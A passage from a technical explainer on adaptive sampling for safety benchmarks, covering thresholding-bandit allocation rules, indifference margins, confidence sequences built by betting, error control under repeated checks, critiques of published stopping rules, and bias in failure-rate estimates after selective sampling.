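An evaluator with 100,000 trajectories to spend faces the fixed-budget version. Locatelli and colleagues measure the difficulty of a set of arms by

H = Σ 1/(gap + ε)²

where ε is a tolerance that the evaluator chooses. With ε at zero, H is about 242,000 for the 1,000-prompt example. The 60 prompts at 8% contribute 150,000 of this, the 900 at 0.1% contribute about 92,000, and the 40 at 50% contribute only 250.

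If the evaluator knew the gaps, a near-optimal plan would be to give each prompt trajectories in proportion to 1/gap², so that n · gap² came out equal everywhere. The algorithm of Locatelli and colleagues, *APT* (Anytime Parameter-free Thresholding), approximates this plan with estimated gaps:

1. Run one trajectory on every prompt.
2. Estimate each prompt's gap as the distance between its observed failure rate and τ, and add ε.
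3. Multiply the result by √n, where n is the number of trajectories the prompt has had. This is the prompt's index.
4. Run the next trajectory on the prompt with the smallest index, and update that index.
5. Repeat step 4 until the budget is spent. Then label each prompt "above" if its observed rate is at or above τ, and "below" otherwise.

The five prompts from the previous section, with 0, 1, 5, 7 and 16 failures in 32 trajectories, have indexes of 0.57, 0.39, 0.32, 0.67 and 2.26 when ε is zero. The evaluator next samples the prompt with five failures, which has the lowest index. If the new trajectory is clean, that prompt's index drops to 0.30 and the evaluator samples it again. If the trajectory is a failure, the index rises to 0.47 and the evaluator samples the prompt with one failure next.

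Locatelli and colleagues prove that, with M arms, the probability of at least one wrong verdict under APT is at most

exp(−T/(64R²H) + 2 ln((ln T + 1)M))

where R describes the noise and equals ½ for pass-or-fail results. Only arms more than ε from the threshold count as errors. They also prove a lower bound for any algorithm, on arms with normally distributed results and a variance of 1. For at least one arrangement of arms with the given gaps, the error probability is no less than

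exp(−3T/H − 4 ln(12(ln T + 1)M))

The lower bound holds even if the evaluator knows the size of every gap and has to learn only which side of the threshold each arm is on. With T samples to divide, at least one arm must receive no more than T/(H · gap²) of them, which is too few to distinguish it reliably from an arm with the same gap on the other side of the threshold.

In both bounds, the error probability falls exponentially in T/H, so H is the right measure of difficulty up to constants. However, at a variance of 1, the coefficients of T/H in the two bounds differ by a factor of 192. In the 1,000-prompt example, the upper bound is uninformative at 100,000 trajectories because it is above 1, and it falls below 5% only at about 88 million trajectories. An evaluator can therefore use H to compare benchmarks or allocations, but not to calculate how many trajectories to generate.

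### Choosing the next prompt or discarding in rounds

Under APT, the evaluator never discards a prompt. A prompt with seven failures in 32 trajectories has an index of 0.67, and the evaluator samples it again once every other index has passed that value. In the survivor-mask procedure, the same prompt would stay flagged. The evaluator also doesn't need to know the total budget in advance under APT, so it can stop at any time.

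Locatelli and colleagues compare APT with CSAR, an earlier successive-rejects method that ends each round by dropping the arm whose average is furthest from the threshold. CSAR's error bound has ln(M) · H₂ in place of H, where H₂ is the largest value of rank/gap² when the gaps are ranked from smallest to largest. For the 1,000-prompt example, ln(M) · H₂ is about 1.04 million, so CSAR's bound requires roughly four times the budget that APT's bound requires. Locatelli and colleagues believe this difference reflects a real weakness of CSAR, because its schedule does not adapt to the data. The survivor-mask procedure doesn't share this weakness, because the number of prompts it drops at each check depends on the data.

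Tirinzoni and Degenne prove for the fixed-confidence version that eliminating wrong answers as soon as the evidence excludes them never delays stopping, compared with testing them all at once under the same sampling rule. In their experiments, which included thresholding, elimination mainly reduced computing time and, to a smaller extent, the number of samples.

In simulations with ten pass-or-fail arms, a threshold of 50% and 500 samples, Locatelli and colleagues found that only a method given the true value of H could outperform APT. Poorly tuned versions of that method did about as badly as uniform allocation.

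Safety thresholds are usually much lower than 50%, and at low thresholds APT has a weakness that these simulations would not show. At τ = 10%, a prompt that fails on its first trajectory has an observed failure rate of 100% and an index of 0.9. A prompt with no failures needs 81 trajectories to reach the same index. In the 1,000-prompt example, using 100,000 trajectories to equalise the indexes would raise them to only about 0.64. The evaluator would therefore never return to the five or so prompts with a true failure rate of 8% that fail on their first trajectory, and would wrongly label them "above". Starting with about 30 trajectories per prompt largely prevents this.

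Choosing one trajectory at a time is also slow when the evaluator could run hundreds in parallel. A practical compromise is to recompute the indexes after each batch and sample the prompts with the smallest indexes in the next one.

### Counting the mistakes

APT's guarantee concerns the chance of making any mistake, which is a strict standard for a large benchmark. If one prompt is almost exactly at the threshold, the evaluator will misjudge it about half the time under any practical allocation. The chance of at least one mistake is then about 50% or more, however accurate the other verdicts are.

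*Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) instead minimises the expected number of misclassified arms. A prompt that is impossible to classify then adds about half a mistake to the expected total, and the evaluator can still do well by classifying the others correctly.

The two goals can lead to very different allocations. Suppose 999 prompts have a risk of 20%, one has a risk of 9.9%, and the budget is 100,000 trajectories. The gap for the 9.9% prompt is a tenth of a percentage point. Allocating trajectories in proportion to 1/gap², as APT aims to do when ε is zero, would give that prompt about 90,900 and each of the others about nine. The evaluator would still misjudge the 9.9% prompt about 16% of the time. About 134 of the others would have no failures in nine trajectories, and the evaluator would wrongly judge them "below". Skipping the 9.9%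 prompt and giving the others 100 trajectories each would reduce those 134 mistakes to about two.

Tao and colleagues start from the allocation an evaluator would choose if the gaps were known. After n trajectories, the chance of misjudging a prompt is at most 2 · exp(−2n · gap²). The sum of these bounds is smallest when one more trajectory would reduce it by the same amount on any sampled prompt, which makes n · gap² + ln(1/gap) equal across those prompts. The logarithm grows as the gap shrinks, so a prompt with a tiny gap receives less than a share proportional to 1/gap², and possibly nothing.

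Their *Logarithmic-Sample Algorithm* (LSA) estimates this quantity from the data. The evaluator samples the prompt with the smallest value of

α · n · (estimated gap)² + ½ ln(n)

where α is a constant that Tao and colleagues set to 1.35 in their main experiments. They replace ln(1/gap) with ½ ln(n) because an estimated gap can be close to zero by chance. The logarithm would then be huge, and the evaluator might never sample that prompt again.

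The extra term also helps with the first-failure problem. At τ = 10%, a prompt that fails on its first trajectory has an LSA index of 1.09, and clean prompts pass that value at 8 trajectories instead of 81.

Tao and colleagues prove that LSA is within constant factors of the best possible result for any set of gaps. In the proof, LSA has a budget more than 100,000 times the ideal method's, though they say they did not try to reduce the constants and expect the real factor to be small. In their three main experiments, each repeated 5,000 times, LSA generally made the fewest mistakes. On the easiest set, APT with a well-chosen ε was statistically indistinguishable from LSA. On the two sets with arms very close to the threshold, LSA was significantly better than every alternative. These experiments used at most 20 arms and a threshold of 50%, so they are weak evidence about benchmarks with thousands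 of prompts and thresholds of 10% or less.

### Hard cases and the indifference margin

A prompt whose risk equals the threshold has a relative entropy of zero, so the rule at the start of this section gives an infinite number of trajectories. Under fixed confidence, the evaluator could sample it forever. Under APT with ε at zero and a 10% threshold, the prompt's index stays around 0.24 however many trajectories it gets, because the estimated gap shrinks as fast as √n grows. Every other prompt's index eventually exceeds that level, and from then on the prompt at the threshold gets most of the budget.

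A cluster of prompts just below the threshold is more likely in practice and harder to handle. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 prompts have a risk of 9%. Resolving them would take about 5,230 trajectories each, or 2.6 million in total. Spending the whole budget of 100,000 on them would provide only 200 each, and about a third would show a failure rate of 10% or more. With APT, the evaluator would label these "above", because the algorithm has no "unresolved" label. LSA wouldn't help either, because it saves budget by neglecting a few prompts that are too hard to resolve, and here such prompts make up half the benchmark.

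The usual remedy is an *indifference margin*, the ε in the definition of H. The evaluator decides in advance to accept either verdict for a prompt within ε of the threshold. Adding ε to every gap keeps H from exceeding M/ε², and under APT the index of a prompt exactly at the threshold then grows with √n, as it does for other prompts. In the example with one prompt at 9.9% and 999 at 20%, a margin of two points reduces the first prompt's share of the budget from 91% to about 3%. The others get about 97 trajectories each, and the evaluator misjudges between three and four of them.

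The evaluator gives up any assurance about prompts inside the margin. With τ at 10% and ε at two points, a prompt that fails 11.9% of the time may be cleared without counting as an error. If 10% is a firm limit, the evaluator can set τ to 8% and keep the same margin. Clearing a prompt above 10% then counts as an error, but acceptable prompts with risks between 6% and 10% may be flagged.

The best size for the margin ε is also hard to know in advance. Tao and colleagues point out that a large ε keeps a small budget from being wasted on prompts it is too small to classify, but with a large budget it withholds trajectories from close prompts that the evaluator could have classified. A safety evaluator should therefore base the margin on which differences in risk matter for the decision, and accept some loss of efficiency.

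### When uniform allocation is just as good

If all the prompts have the same gap and similar noise, each needs about the same number of trajectories, and uniform allocation is close to optimal. Locatelli and colleagues note this for arms of nearly equal difficulty. The evaluator can still save a little by stopping early on prompts whose results happen to be clear, but no prompt is much easier than the rest, so there is little budget to reallocate.

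*The Influence of Shape Constraints on the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Cheshire, Menard and Carpentier, 2020) shows that this case limits what any algorithm can guarantee in general. The paper measures an algorithm's error by the largest gap among the arms it misclassifies. The lowest average error that an algorithm can guarantee on every possible set of arms is proportional to √(M ln(M)/T), and uniform allocation achieves it. So unless the gaps vary, adaptive sampling can improve on uniform allocation by at most a constant factor.

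Uniform allocation can need far more samples than optimal allocation when the arms' distances from the threshold vary widely. Tao and colleagues construct a set in which one arm is close to the threshold and the rest are far away. With 1,001 arms, the close arm is about 3 points from the threshold and the others are about 32 points away. Uniform allocation gives every arm as many samples as the close one needs, so the ratio of its total budget to the optimal budget for the same accuracy grows in proportion to the number of arms.

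A known order among the arms would help even more. If the averages rise from one arm to the next, as the effects of increasing drug doses might, the experimenter can search for the point where they cross the threshold and skip most of the arms. Cheshire, Ménard and Carpentier (2021), in *Problem Dependent View on Structured Thresholding Bandit Problems*, prove that only the smallest gap then determines the difficulty, up to constants and logarithmic terms. Prompts in a safety benchmark normally have no such order.

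H also doesn't include differences in noise between arms. *Asynchronous Parallel Empirical Variance Guided Algorithms for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2017) uses a measure of difficulty that includes each arm's variance. Variance matters for low thresholds because a prompt that almost never fails is much less noisy than one that fails 20% of the time.

Before choosing an adaptive method, an evaluator can use the share of hard prompts to estimate the most that method could gain. If a fraction f of the prompts is hard, giving them the entire generation budget multiplies the trajectories per hard prompt by 1/f. This factor is about 17 when 6% of prompts are hard, as in the 1,000-prompt example at a 10% threshold, but only two when half are.

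The fraction of hard prompts depends on both the threshold and the benchmark. At τ = 1%, the 900 prompts with a risk of 0.1% also count as hard and need about 445 trajectories each, and the factor falls to about 1.1.

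## Valid decisions under repeated checking

A 95% confidence limit has an error rate of at most 5% if the evaluator computes it once, after a preset number of trajectories. In the survivor-mask procedure, the evaluator computes it after every batch, and one wrong interval is enough to produce a wrong verdict.

### Errors from repeated checks

Suppose a prompt's true risk is exactly 10% and the threshold τ is also 10%. Clearing the prompt is then a mistake, because its risk is not below τ. With one-sided 95% limits, the evaluator clears it after 0 failures in 29 trajectories, at most 1 in 46, or at most 2 in 61. If the evaluator checks only once, at one of these sample sizes, the chance of wrongly clearing the prompt is 4.7%, 4.8% or 4.9%, respectively.

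An evaluator who checks at all three points can clear the prompt for the first time in three ways:

- At 29 trajectories, if all are clean. The probability is 0.9^29, or 4.7%.
- At 46, if one of the first 29 fails and the next 17 are clean. The probability is 29 · 0.1 · 0.9^45, or 2.5%.
- At 61, if exactly two of the first 46 fail, including at least one of the first 29, and the next 15 are clean. There are 899 such pairs, so the probability is 899 · 0.1² · 0.9^59, or 1.8%.

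The first three checks together give an error probability of 9.0%. Adding five more checks, at the smallest sample sizes that allow a prompt to be cleared with three to seven failures (76, 89, 103, 116 and 129 trajectories), raises it to 13.9%. The error is less likely for prompts whose true risk is further above the threshold. At a true risk of 12%, the evaluator wrongly clears the prompt 4.2% of the time with the first three checks, compared with 2.5% for a single check at 29 trajectories.

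For a prompt whose true risk is exactly at the threshold, the error rate approaches 100% as checking continues. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed rate keeps straying from the true rate by more than any fixed number of standard errors, though less and less often. An evaluator who keeps checking an ordinary confidence interval will therefore eventually see it exclude the true risk. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) uses the same law to find how fast intervals can shrink while remaining valid under repeated checking.

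### Errors across many prompts

Testing many prompts also creates more chances for error. If 100 of 1,000 prompts have risks just above 10%, the three checks above wrongly clear about nine of them.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error probability δ equally among the M prompts. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so allowing each prompt δ/M keeps the total within δ. With δ at 5% and 1,000 prompts, each prompt gets 0.005%. Concluding that a prompt's rate is below 10% then takes 94 clean trajectories instead of 29.

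The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so 10,000 prompts need 116 clean trajectories each. But in the 1,000-prompt example, an initial batch of 94 per prompt would still use 94,000 of the 100,000 trajectories. Resolving every prompt would take about 340,000 trajectories at the corrected error level under the previous section's planning rule, compared with about 103,000 at 5% per prompt.

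### Why valid intervals protect every verdict

Let pᵢ be the true risk of prompt i, and let Lᵢ(t) and Uᵢ(t) be the lower and upper limits of its interval at check t. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, pᵢ lies between Lᵢ(t) and Uᵢ(t) for every prompt i and every check t. Then, with at least the same probability, the evaluator classifies every discarded prompt correctly.

If every interval contains the true risk, every verdict is correct. When the evaluator discards prompt i as "below" at check t, Uᵢ(t) is below τ, and pᵢ is at most Uᵢ(t), so pᵢ is also below τ. When the evaluator discards the prompt as "above", Lᵢ(t) is above τ, and pᵢ is at least Lᵢ(t), so pᵢ is also above τ. A wrong verdict therefore requires at least one interval to miss its true risk, which happens with probability at most δ.

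The proof holds however the evaluator chooses the next prompt and whenever the evaluation ends. The evaluator can use any mask, cap or ranking, as long as the intervals all hold simultaneously under that sampling scheme. The guarantee covers only verdicts, so an evaluator could satisfy it by leaving every prompt unresolved.

One-sided limits are enough here because each prompt can be misclassified in only one direction. The evaluator can wrongly clear a prompt only if its risk is above τ and wrongly flag it only if its risk is below τ, so the evaluator need not split the prompt's error allowance between the two directions.

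### Dividing the error among rounds

If the evaluator plans R rounds in advance, each check on each of the M prompts can have an error of δ/(M · R). With one prompt, three checks and δ = 5%, each check can have an error of 1.67%. The evaluator then clears the prompt if it sees no failures in 39 trajectories, at most 1 failure in 58, or at most 2 failures in 75.

At a true risk of 10%, these three checks together err 3.3% of the time. Adding their separate error rates overstates the total because the checks share trajectories, so a prompt that would pass one would often pass another. An evaluator who fixes the checkpoints in advance can calculate the joint error exactly, as in the 9.0% example, and choose less demanding limits. Clearing at 35, 53 and 70 trajectories keeps the joint error at 4.9%. Clinical trials with planned interim analyses, known as *group-sequential designs*, use the same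 method.

If the number of rounds is open, the evaluator can allow an error of δ/(k(k + 1)) at round k, again divided by M for many prompts. The allowances add up to δ because

1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1)

and all the intermediate terms cancel in the sum. Half the allowance goes to the first round, a sixth to the second and a twelfth to the third. With 1,000 prompts, a check at round 10 needs about 20% more trajectories than it would under a plan for exactly ten rounds, while a check at round 1 needs about 13% fewer.

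Both schemes use ordinary intervals, so the trajectory counts at which the evaluator checks a prompt must not depend on that prompt's own results. Batch sizes may depend on how many other prompts survive if results on different prompts are independent. But under APT, a prompt's own failures affect when it receives its next trajectory, so the evaluator should either check each prompt only at counts fixed beforehand or use intervals valid at every count.

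### Betting against the threshold

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − α, all contain the true value. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that this is equivalent to the interval at the stopping point containing the true value with probability at least 1 − α, whatever stopping rule the experimenter uses.

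Betting is an intuitive way to build a confidence sequence. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes an imaginary gambler who bets against a candidate value for the mean. The statistician rejects that value if the gambler makes enough money.

To test whether a prompt's risk is 10%, give the gambler one unit of wealth. Before each trajectory, the gambler chooses a guess q for the risk. A failure multiplies the gambler's wealth by q/0.1, and a clean trajectory multiplies it by (1 − q)/0.9. If the risk really is 10%, the average multiplier is

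0.1 · q/0.1 + 0.9 · (1 − q)/0.9 = q + (1 − q) = 1

The game is therefore fair for any q. If q is below 10% and the true risk is above 10%, the average multiplier is below 1, so the gambler loses on average. One game with guesses below 10% can then test every risk at or above 10%.

Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 units. In a fair or losing game, no quitting rule can raise the average final wealth above the initial 1 unit. If the gambler reached 20 units more than one time in 20, those wins alone would push the average above 1. The chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the game lasts. This result, called *Ville's inequality*, allows the evaluator to check after every trajectory and clear the prompt once the wealth reaches 20.

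The gambler's wealth is an *e-process*, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under any stopping rule if the tested hypothesis is true. A large value is evidence against the hypothesis.

For example, a gambler who always guesses q = 2% multiplies wealth by 1.089 after each clean trajectory and by 0.2 after each failure. The wealth reaches 20 after 36 clean trajectories, or at 56 trajectories with one failure and 75 with two. The table compares this rule with the earlier ones for a single prompt:

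| Rule | Clears with 0 failures | With 1 failure | With 2 failures | Chance of clearing a prompt at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected 95% limits | 29 | 46 | 61 | 9.0% over three checks |
| 5% divided by three | 39 | 58 | 75 | 3.3% over three checks |
| Exact joint calculation | 35 | 53 | 70 | 4.9% over three checks |
| Betting with q = 2% | 36 | 56 | 75 | At most 5% over any number of checks |

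The game's validity doesn't depend on q, but q affects how fast the wealth grows. If q equals the true risk p, the logarithm of the wealth grows by kl(p, τ) per trajectory on average, so reaching 1/δ takes roughly ln(1/δ)/kl(p, τ) trajectories. This is the planning rule from the previous section.

A poor guess for q can prevent a verdict. With q = 0%, the wealth passes 20 after 29 clean trajectories, but a single failure reduces it to zero permanently. With q = 2%, the wealth tends to grow only if the true risk is below about 5%. A prompt with a risk of 8% is below the threshold, but the wealth would usually shrink toward zero before reaching 20. Howard and colleagues describe the same defect in confidence sequences built from Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which also compares the tested value with a single alternative. Those intervals never shrink to zero width.

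The gambler can avoid this problem by changing the guess as results arrive, basing each guess only on earlier trajectories, or by dividing the initial wealth among several guesses. Spreading the wealth evenly over all guesses from 0% to 10% raises the requirement to 43 clean trajectories, but it eventually clears any prompt whose risk is below 10%.

### From bets to intervals

To build a confidence interval, the evaluator runs a separate betting game against each candidate risk m. The interval contains every candidate for which the gambler's wealth has not reached 1/α. The chance of ever excluding the true risk is at most α, no matter how many times the evaluator checks.

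For pass-or-fail results, spreading each gambler's wealth evenly over all guesses from 0% to 100% gives a simple formula. After k failures in n trajectories, the wealth in the game against m is

1/((n + 1) · P(k failures in n, if the risk is m))

where P is the binomial probability. At α = 5%, the evaluator keeps every m for which that probability is greater than 0.05/(n + 1).

With 80 failures in 1,000 trajectories, the confidence sequence gives an interval from 5.2% to 11.6%, which leaves the prompt unresolved at a 10% threshold. The ordinary two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 6.4% to 9.9%, so an evaluator who used it would clear the prompt.

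The confidence sequence in this example is a little less than twice as wide. Howard and colleagues report similar widening for one of their constructions, which stays at most twice as wide as the ordinary normal-approximation interval as the sample size grows by five orders of magnitude. Doubling the width can quadruple the number of trajectories a prompt needs.

Howard and colleagues also give a closed formula. It applies to results with a noise scale of 1, and pass-or-fail results have a scale of at most ½, so halving its margin gives

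k/n ± 0.85 · √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/α))/n)

This version is easy to compute but a poor choice for low thresholds, because it allows for as much noise as a prompt with a 50% risk would have. With α at 5%, it needs 416 clean trajectories to show that a prompt's risk is below 10%. Howard and colleagues recommend the closed form only where simplicity is vital. Betting methods adapt to the lower noise of a prompt that rarely fails, and they also work for scores between 0 and 1, such as a judge's partial credit.

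No confidence sequence is narrowest at every sample size. The total error probability over all checks is at most α, so a sequence that is narrower late in the evaluation has to be wider early on, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* explains. An evaluator that caps the number of generations per prompt doesn't need the error guarantee to hold beyond that cap. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) constructs confidence sequences for a range of sample sizes chosen in advance. Throughout that range, they stay close to the Chernoff bound, a standard limit for a single check.

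### Any mistake or a share of mistakes

The corrections so far control the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of making even one wrong verdict. The *false discovery rate* is a looser standard. For cleared prompts, it is the expected share that the evaluator cleared by mistake, where the share is zero if the evaluator cleared none.

The usual method for controlling the false discovery rate, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, becomes more lenient as more prompts clear. Its basic form requires a single check and independent results across prompts. The evaluator computes each prompt's p-value, which for a clean record of n trajectories at τ = 10% is 0.9^n, and sorts the prompts by p-value from smallest to largest. The evaluator then finds the largest j for which the j-th p-value is at most j · δ/M and clears the first j prompts.

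For example, a benchmark might contain 900 prompts with a 0.1% risk and 100 with risks just above 10%. After 30 trajectories per prompt, about 877 prompts have clean records, each with a p-value of 4.2%. The limit for 877 prompts out of 1,000 is 4.4%, so all 877 clear. The procedure requires 30 clean trajectories per prompt, while Bonferroni requires 94.

However, about four of the cleared prompts have risks above 10%. They make up only 0.5% of the cleared prompts, well within a 5% false discovery rate. That may be acceptable to an evaluator who wants to count risky prompts, but not to one who assumes every cleared prompt is safe to expose to hostile users. The many easy prompts also dilute the error rate, and adding more harmless prompts to the benchmark would lower it further without removing any of the four mistakes.

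For repeated checks, the evaluator can replace p-values with betting wealth. The procedure then clears the largest group of j prompts that each have wealth of at least M/(j · δ). This remains valid even if results on different prompts are dependent. An evaluator could also control the family-wise error rate for clearing, to protect against releasing a dangerous prompt from further scrutiny, while controlling the false discovery rate may be enough for flags that a person will review anyway.

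### Evidence from model leaderboards

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured how repeated checking affects leaderboards, which rank models by average benchmark score. In each of 5,000 simulations, six equally accurate models answered 2,000 questions, so any claim that one model was better than another was false.

The researchers compared their sequential method with two conventional ones, both of which corrected for comparing many pairs of models. At a single planned check and a nominal error rate of 5%, the conventional methods produced false claims in 3.3% and 3.6% of runs. With 200 evenly spaced checks, one conventional method produced false claims in 30% of runs and the other in 51%, compared with 1.6% for the sequential method.

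The conventional methods failed even though they corrected for multiple comparisons at every check. Likewise, an evaluator who applies a Bonferroni correction across prompts still needs protection across rounds. Exact ties were the hardest case. When the models were nearly tied, with some accuracy gaps of 0.4 percentage points, the conventional methods' error rates fell to 4.6% and 11.7%. This resembles the difference between a prompt exactly at the threshold and one slightly above or below it.

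Khosravi and Huo also measured how many fewer true differences the sequential method finds in exchange for its guarantee. One simulation had 13 true differences between pairs of models. After all 2,000 questions, the conventional methods found an average of 12.98 when run once, and the sequential method found 12.79 while checking 200 times. When some models were nearly tied, the averages were 11.97 and 11.62 out of 15 true differences.

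On real data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the sequential method initially found fewer of the true differences among the top 20 models, trailing the conventional methods by up to eight percentage points after a quarter of a benchmark. At the halfway point, it matched or exceeded the strongest conventional method on five of six benchmarks and trailed by four points on the other. It pulled ahead later partly because it accounts for how few questions remain in a finite benchmark. This late advantage would not apply to trajectories, since an evaluator can always generate more of them.

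The sequential method assigns each ordered pair of models a gambler who bets that the first will outscore the second. Bet size mattered more than the correction for multiple comparisons. With six models whose accuracies were about two points apart, a fixed bet of 25% of the gambler's wealth detected 6.5 of 15 differences after 5,000 questions and 7.0 after 20,000. A mixture of five bet sizes detected 14.0.

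Khosravi and Huo also prove that an evaluator can permanently drop a model at any time, based on the scores observed so far, without losing the guarantee. Each gambler's wealth then stays at its last value. In a simulation to identify the top three of 20 models, dropping each model once its own status was settled used 22% of a full evaluation, whereas continuing with every model until all were settled used 84%. A survivor mask can save budget in the same way, although the 22% figure is weak evidence of the savings on a benchmark of prompts with different gaps.

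### Stopping rules in published methods

Published adaptive evaluations don't always account for repeated checks. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes a protocol for evaluating language models on software engineering tasks. The evaluator starts with a minimum number of runs, then adds one at a time and recomputes a confidence interval after each. Sampling stops when the interval is narrow enough or the token budget runs out. For pass-or-fail results, the method uses an ordinary Wilson interval with no correction for the repeated checks, though Ortin recommends assessing the stopping rule and the interval's coverage together.

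A width rule is less vulnerable to repeated checking than a threshold rule because it doesn't stop when the interval excludes a particular value. Suppose the true risk is 10% and the target width is 10 percentage points. The final Wilson interval falls wholly below the true risk only if the first 35 trajectories are clean. The chance of that is 2.5%, which is what a 95% interval normally allows on one side. But an evaluator who uses the same repeatedly updated intervals to clear prompts at a threshold needs to correct for the repeated checking.

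In Ortin's case study, one run was a full pass through the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, and the intervals came from resampling the runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite met the target width at the minimum of 30 runs, so its interval was checked only once. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B needed 67 runs and therefore 38 checks. The models' average success rates differed by 11 percentage points and each interval was less than one point wide, so a correction for repeated checking would not change which model did better.

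Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, does aim for a guarantee at every sample size. The method samples replies to one prompt until it can place the failure rate above or below a limit, and otherwise returns "undecided". The printed margin around the observed rate is

√(ln(2 · log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n))

This formula doesn't support the claimed guarantee. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for a single check, it allows an error of δ/log₂(2n) at n samples, which is δ at one sample, δ/2 at two, δ/3 at four and δ/4 at eight. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, whereas the series 1/(k(k + 1)) has a finite sum. At a true failure rate of 50%, a sharper form of the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the interval is certain to exclude the true rate eventually.

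Mohandas credits the margin to earlier work by Howard and colleagues, but the closed formula in that work gives a wider margin. At 40 samples and δ = 5%, the Howard formula gives 31.0 percentage points and Mohandas's gives 26.3. The flaw matters less at low failure rates, where both margins greatly overstate the noise, but evaluators should not use Mohandas's printed formula as a confidence sequence.

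The reported sample counts also don't match the printed rule. With a limit of 40% and δ at 5%, the rule needs at least 17 samples to accept a prompt, even if none fails, and at least 7 to reject one, even if all fail. Mohandas reports averages of 9.3 samples for easy prompts, all accepted, and 6.1 for hard prompts, all rejected. The experiments must therefore have used a different rule or different settings.

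A valid guarantee may require more samples than a small budget allows. In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a stopping rule for finding the answer a model gives most often. It has a certified mode, with intervals valid at all sample sizes, and a practical mode, with intervals valid only at the current sample size. With at most 16 samples per question, the certified mode could not reach its required confidence, so the language-model experiments used the practical mode. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this mode used 22.3% fewer samples than drawing eight per question but declined to answer 18.8% of the questions. Liu and colleagues state that the practical mode has no theoretical guarantee and relies on empirical calibration.

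### Confirming verdicts with fresh trajectories

An evaluator can also use the adaptive evaluation as a pilot and confirm its most important verdicts on fresh trajectories. The steps are:

1. Run the pilot with any stopping rule and select the verdicts to confirm.
2. Fix the number of new trajectories, the test and the error allowance for each selected prompt.
3. Run the new trajectories and test them once, without adding the pilot's counts.

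An ordinary confidence limit is valid for this test because the evaluator fixes the sample size and the question before seeing the new results. The correction for multiple prompts covers only the flagged ones. In the 1,000-prompt example with one top-up, the evaluator flags about 41 prompts, roughly one of them wrongly. Dividing 5% by 41 gives an error allowance of 0.12% per prompt. With that allowance, 10 failures in a prompt's 30 new trajectories are enough to confirm that its risk is above 10%.

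This check uses 1,230 trajectories and confirms about 39 of the 40 prompts that have a 50% risk. A wrongly flagged prompt with an 8% risk has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing it. Confirming the cleared prompts takes many more trajectories. For more than 900 of them, the Bonferroni correction again requires over 90 clean trajectories each, so the pilot would save little.

The main drawback is that the evaluator can't use the pilot's trajectories as evidence for the confirmed verdicts. This loss can become small when the required confidence is very high. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of choosing the most accurate of several prediction rules with few labels. They show that the number of labels a pilot-then-confirm procedure needs approaches the leading term of the minimum requirement as first the permitted error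 and then the accuracy gap approach zero.

Fresh trajectories also avoid the bias that early stopping introduces into reported failure rates. But the evaluator has to accept the confirmation result, because running another fresh sample whenever a prompt narrowly fails, and keeping the first success, would bring back the problem of repeated checks.

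## Estimating rates and averages after selective sampling

An evaluator can reach the right verdict on a prompt and still estimate its risk poorly. In the 1,000-prompt example, about 872 of the 900 safest prompts correctly clear after 32 clean trajectories, but each has an observed rate of 0% and a true risk of 0.1%. A verdict is correct if the interval is on the correct side of τ, even when the observed rate k/n is not close to the true risk p. Once the decision to keep sampling depends on k, k/n is also no longer right on average. Confidence sequences don't correct this bias, because they only guarantee that the interval contains the true risk.

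### Stopping after clean results

Suppose the evaluator runs ten trajectories on a prompt, stops if none fails, and otherwise runs 30 more. The estimated failure rate is 0% if the evaluator stops after ten, and otherwise the number of failures in all 40 trajectories divided by 40.

Averaged over all evaluations, the first ten trajectories contribute 10p failures. The other 30 contribute 30p, but only when the evaluator continues, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. The expected estimate is therefore

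(10p + 30p · (1 − (1 − p)^10)) / 40 = p − 0.75p(1 − p)^10

The average reported risk is 7.4% when the true risk is 10%, and 0.8% when the true risk is 2%. When the true risk is 30%, the average is only slightly too low, at 29.4%, because ten clean trajectories are rare at that level of risk.

The bias arises because the evaluator samples further only after seeing a failure, which tends to correct overestimates but leaves estimates of 0% unchanged. At a 10% risk, 35% of evaluations start with ten clean trajectories and stay at 0%. In the rest, the first ten trajectories have an average failure rate of 15.4%, and the next 30 lower it to 11.3%. Across all evaluations, the average estimate is therefore 7.4% rather than 10%.

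Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, for a wide class of sampling rules, the expected sample average of every option is at or below its true mean after any fixed number of rounds. The two are equal only if the number of samples an option receives doesn't depend on its own results. The theorem applies to rules that meet two conditions. *Exploit* requires that if the experimenter would sample an option at its current average, they would also sample it at a higher one, all else being equal. *Independence of irrelevant options* requires that when the experimenter passes over an option, its results don't affect which other option they sample.

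In one small example, an experimenter samples two pass-or-fail options once each, then gives a third sample to whichever did better, or to the first if they tie. If both options have a true pass rate of 50%, each option's observed pass rate averages 43.75%.

For prompts, a failure counts as a high result. A survivor mask that drops only cleared prompts meets both conditions if the evaluator always samples the survivor with the fewest trajectories, so the resulting estimates understate risk. A mask that also drops flagged prompts violates Exploit. With a 10% threshold, a prompt with seven failures in 32 trajectories gets no more trajectories, although one with three failures does. APT also violates Exploit, because it samples a prompt less as its observed failure rate rises further above the threshold.

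### Stopping after failures

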